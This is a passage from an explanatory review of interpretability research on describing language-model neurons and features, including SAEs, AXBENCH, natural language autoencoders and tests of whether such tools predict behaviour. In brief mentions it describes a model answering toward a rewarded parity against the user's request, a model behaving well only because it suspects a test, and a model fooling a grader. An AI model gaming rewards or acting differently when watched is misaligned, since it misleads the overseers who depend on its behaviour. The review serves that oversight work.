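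*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the output. Atticus Geiger co-authored both this paper and Huang et al.'s. In one example, a feature activates on competitive business text, such as a passage about a bidding war, and promotes the word "war" in the output. A description drawn only from the activating text mentions bidding and competition but leaves out war.

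For the output test, they fixed a feature at a high value while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think that", then did the same with two random features. A language model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the first feature's description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. They compared descriptions based on text that activates the feature with descriptions based on two kinds of evidence about its output. Vocabulary projection uses the model's weights to calculate which tokens the feature promotes, and token change records which tokens gain or lose most when the feature is amplified.

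| Evidence behind the description | Gemma-2-2B, residual SAE | Gemma-2-2B, MLP SAE | Llama-3.1-8B, residual SAE | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
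| All three together | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

Each cell gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. (A residual SAE works on the list of numbers that passes between layers, and an MLP SAE on the output of a feed-forward step.)

The neuron results are the closest match to the 2023 experiment. Descriptions based on activating text passed the output test 36.9 percent of the time, barely above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, even though 85.6 percent passed the input test. Using output evidence raised the output pass rate to 45.8 percent at most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers change the model's internal state gradually and so are harder to steer, which means some of these failures may not be due to errors in the descriptions. Combining all three kinds of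 evidence worked well for Gemma's SAE features but barely changed the already high output score for Llama's.

The 85.6 percent doesn't mean that descriptions of neurons had become accurate since 2023. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and a description passed if the first five activated it more on average. The description "days of the week" could easily pass, since the test wouldn't reveal that the neuron also activates on "Google". Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge in a later version that this pass-or-fail rule may oversimplify how features behave.

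Better explainer models have so far improved explanations of activations more than explanations of effects. *SAEExplainer* includes results on the same two tests for SAE features in six layers of three models. Replacing the default explainer, GPT-4o mini, with GPT-5 raised the input score by 5 to 21 points, while the change in the output score ranged from −2 to +7. The paper's own explainer did better on the output test in most of these layers. Besides a text prompt, it receives the feature's direction inside the model, which determines what the feature adds to the model's computation. In Gemma-2-9B, however, its output score declined towards the last layers while its input score stayed above 80 percent.

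A feature can also track a concept closely but have no visible effect on whether the model expresses it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had AI agents search for an SAE feature that represents Portuguese, then amplified each agent's choice while the model answered six unrelated prompts. Three agents chose a feature that switched the answers to fluent Portuguese. Four others chose features whose activations correlated with Portuguese, but amplifying them produced no Portuguese in any of the answers.

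## Is the language at fault, or the choice of neurons?

Huang and colleagues end their paper with two possible reasons for the poor results. English may be too vague for explaining a model, and a single neuron may be the wrong thing to explain. They are more optimistic about formal-language explanations of groups of neurons acting together. Later researchers have tried changing both the language and the unit being explained.

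### Vague explanations

GPT-4 explained one neuron as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This explanation leaves unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark, which ends a sentence, because "specifically" may limit the explanation to periods. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both.

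In conversation, people settle such questions by asking what the speaker meant, but readers of OpenAI's explanations can't do that. Researchers could define a stricter English for explanations, but readers would then have to learn its rules. Huang and colleagues argue that it may then be better to use a language that already has exact rules, such as a programming language.

The examples show that many explanations make no definite prediction for some inputs, but they don't show that vagueness caused the measured errors. Huang et al. removed ambiguous sentences from their test of activations, and many of the remaining predictions that failed are wrong however the explanation is read. For example, a neuron explained as "the word 'most' and words related to comparison" activated on "most people" but not on "the most talented artist". The explanation includes the word but omits the context in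 which the neuron responds to it, which GPT-4 could have described in ordinary English.

Vagueness explains even less of the failure in the intervention test, because Huang et al. grouped the explanations under broad concepts. The explanation "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" is about numbers however one reads "particularly". It doesn't specify what the neuron does with a number, but an exact description of the text that activates the neuron, such as a program that returns "true" for every number, wouldn't either.

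### Descriptions in a structured language

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, built a structured language for describing SAE features. It resembles regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, and has three basic elements:

- `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` also matches variants such as "colors" and "coloring".
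- `[:field color:]` matches words for colors, such as "red" and "blue".

These elements can follow one another, form alternatives or apply only in a given context. In this notation, the neuron that activates on names of days of the week and internet platforms when they follow "on" might be written as `[:symbol on:]([:field day of the week:]|[:field internet platform:])`.

Boggust et al. had GPT-4o mini describe features of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B in this language and in English. The structured descriptions were about as accurate as the English ones and shorter. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 for English descriptions from a prompt based on OpenAI's and 139 for those from a newer prompt. When GPT-4o mini was given different samples of text for the same feature, it produced an identical structured description 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent and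 zero for the two English prompts. Consistent descriptions make it easier to notice that two features do the same job.

Boggust et al. also asked 24 AI experts to read descriptions and write phrases that would activate a feature, plus a near miss that wouldn't. After only a short introduction to the language, the experts did as well or better with the structured descriptions on 9 of 12 features. One exception was a feature for weekdays in full sentences. Its structured description, `[:field days of the week:]`, led many participants to write only "Monday", which activated the feature slightly.

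The language doesn't remove all vagueness, because an English word still defines each field. For example, `[:field musician:]` described a feature that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader would also expect the feature to activate on "guitarist". The language also doesn't solve the problem of polysemantic features. It can join two unrelated meanings with an "or", but descriptions of more complex features turn into long, incoherent lists.

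Writing the descriptions in a more exact, structured language did not make them clearly more accurate, which suggests that vagueness did not cause most of the errors. The structured descriptions also had no clear advantage on one accuracy measure, which compares a description with the text a model writes when researchers amplify the feature. GPT-4o mini had learned the language from a short prompt and sometimes misused it, so an explainer trained to use it might benefit more.

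### Concepts spread over many neurons

The choice of neurons could account for both failures in the 2023 tests. If superposition spreads a concept over many neurons, a phrase for that concept will match none of them well, and changing one neuron will have little effect. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend studying groups of neurons and other parts of the model, such as attention heads.

SAEs are the main alternative. An SAE takes the list of numbers **x** that a model holds at one token and computes

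$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The list **z** is much longer than **x** but consists mostly of zeros. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and σ is a function that sets weak activations to zero. Training minimizes

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_0$$

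The first term is the error in reconstructing **x**, the second counts the active features, and λ sets the balance between them. An active feature adds a fixed pattern to the reconstruction. That pattern can involve every number in the list, so a feature can represent a concept that no single neuron represents. Training doesn't label the features, so researchers add labels afterwards, usually with a procedure derived from OpenAI's.

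Four of the five authors of the 2023 paper helped to test these labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They tested whether a feature could detect its concept in text, and whether amplifying the feature would make the model write about that concept. One simple alternative was the difference in means:

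$$\mathbf{w} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ is the model's average list of internal values over texts that contain the concept, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ is the average over texts that don't. The experimenter can use **w** to detect the concept or add it to the model's internal values to steer its output.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
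| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-cost method | not tested | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines a language model's ratings of how well the answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English.

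The second row is the most informative. When Wu et al. used labelled examples to choose a feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE often contained a feature that tracked the concept, but the automated label pointed to a different one. Wu et al. blame the poor results at least partly on the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But the better detectors steered no better, so a wrong label can't be the only problem. (The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.)

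In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features without a language model. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts by topic. They matched each feature to the tag that best fitted its activations, filtered the matches by an estimate of the feature's effect on the output, and kept the 50 best. In Gemma-2-9B, the features matched to tags from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in the 2025 test, but less well than prompting.

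Removing the filter for output effects made only a modest difference, so a good match between a feature's activations and a human tag was often enough to find a feature with the corresponding effect. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen. Selection probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier result. Wu et al. needed a feature for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches and tune the steering strength for each one. The features they selected also steered better than random ones under their original automated labels, so better labels are not the whole explanation. Their results show that some SAE features work well for steering a model's behaviour, but not that a typical labelled feature does.

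### Small groups of neurons that control behaviour

Meanwhile, neurons have turned out to be a better unit than the 2023 paper suggested. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. (Zhengxuan Wu, who co-led the work, was also an author of the 2023 paper.) After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Arora et al. measured this preference, *m*, as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. They then estimated how much each neuron contributes to it:

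$$\text{Attr}(v) = \left(v(x) - v(x')\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The first factor is the change in the neuron's activation between the sentence *x* and a version *x′* whose subject has the other number. The second is how strongly *m* responds to the neuron, calculated in a simplified version of the model. Arora et al. kept the neurons with the highest estimates, set all the others to their average activations in the original model, and calculated

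$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m*(*C*) is the model's preference when only the chosen neurons are left intact, *m*(*M*) is the unaltered model's preference, and *m*(∅) is the preference when every neuron is set to its average. A score of 1 means that the chosen neurons alone reproduce the whole preference.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and with about 200 the score was close to 1. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all the preference. A circuit of SAE features needed to be about as large. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers had used the output of the feed-forward step, which mixes the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from that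 output.

Even a single neuron could have a large effect. Arora et al. asked the model 50 questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas. By scaling one neuron's activation, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples, such as from Austin to Texas.

This is consistent with the 2023 finding that no single neuron changed the answer as expected. The neuron seems to help the model decide to name a capital, but it may not carry any information about which one. Its value would probably be similar for a question about Dallas and one about Chicago, so swapping the two values would probably leave the answer unchanged, which Huang et al. would have counted as a failure. The models also differ, and Arora et al. suggest that the design of newer feed-forward layers may let a model represent more features while using fewer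 neurons at a time.

The result narrows the case against neurons. A couple of hundred neurons can work as well as SAE features if researchers choose them by their estimated effect on the output. Choosing them by OpenAI's explanations had mostly worked no better than chance.

Someone still has to describe the neurons chosen by effect, and Arora et al. acknowledge that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automated descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. Changing each of five groups altered the top answer in line with that group's supposed role, but changing the group for the concept of a state did not.

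### Describing a model's whole state at a token

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) changes both the unit and the language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed it at Anthropic. One copy of the model, the verbalizer *V*, turns the full list of numbers **h** at a token into a few short paragraphs of English. A second copy, the reconstructor *R*, sees only this text and tries to recover the list. Training minimizes the average error:

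$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h}))\|^2$$

The reconstructions capture 60 to 80 percent of the variation in **h**. The descriptions stay readable because training starts from summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's model, and penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Low reconstruction error doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente et al. found that they often contain false details about the input, such as the name of a king whom the input never mentions.

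There is some causal evidence for the NLA's descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's internal values. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

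In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model in the same way, it gave odd numbers much more often. This experiment is the more convincing of the two because the edited text didn't mention the answer the model then gave.

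Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successful reconstruction only shows that a description identifies the model's internal state. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the state, in which case the description would score just as well even if the second were false. They point out that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved, which is hard to explain if the training objective rewards truth.

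They think the editing experiments don't show that reconstruction is a good test, because the evidence comes from steering the model and not from the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the second experiment revealed a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions could have responded in the same way. They are right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente et al. accept that training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. But the experiments are good evidence that the edited parts of these two descriptions correspond to something the model uses. Descriptions that haven't been tested this way don't have that support.

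### Can the descriptions predict behaviour?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted in the model. Three of the four authors had also worked on NLAs. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", it did so in only 1 of 30.

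An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and estimated the probability that an edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it had shifted its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less. In some runs, the agent could also consult one of three tools up to five times: labelled SAE features, an NLA, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

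None of the tools improved the agent's predictions for either model studied. This held for agents from OpenAI and Google, and also after another AI spent a night optimizing how the agent used the tools. The tools sometimes gave the agent a useful clue, but at other times misled it or left out the relevant information. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The NLA's output included the causal link explicitly for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour. OpenAI's explanations similarly left out a neuron's effects.

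Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to generalize too far. The agent could only read the model's internal values, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The study therefore didn't test steering or swapping. Some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit, so nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do. The same kinds of tools have helped find behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, perhaps because such training leaves concepts in the model's activations that have no source in the prompt.

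In the experiments in *Would this change your answer?*, anyone who can run the model can try the edit directly. Developers need interpretability most when they can't do this, such as when they want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The online summary, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, adds that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. A model that is trying to fool a grader might represent what it is doing more clearly. The authors still consider the failure on simple cases a discouraging sign for harder ones, and recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.
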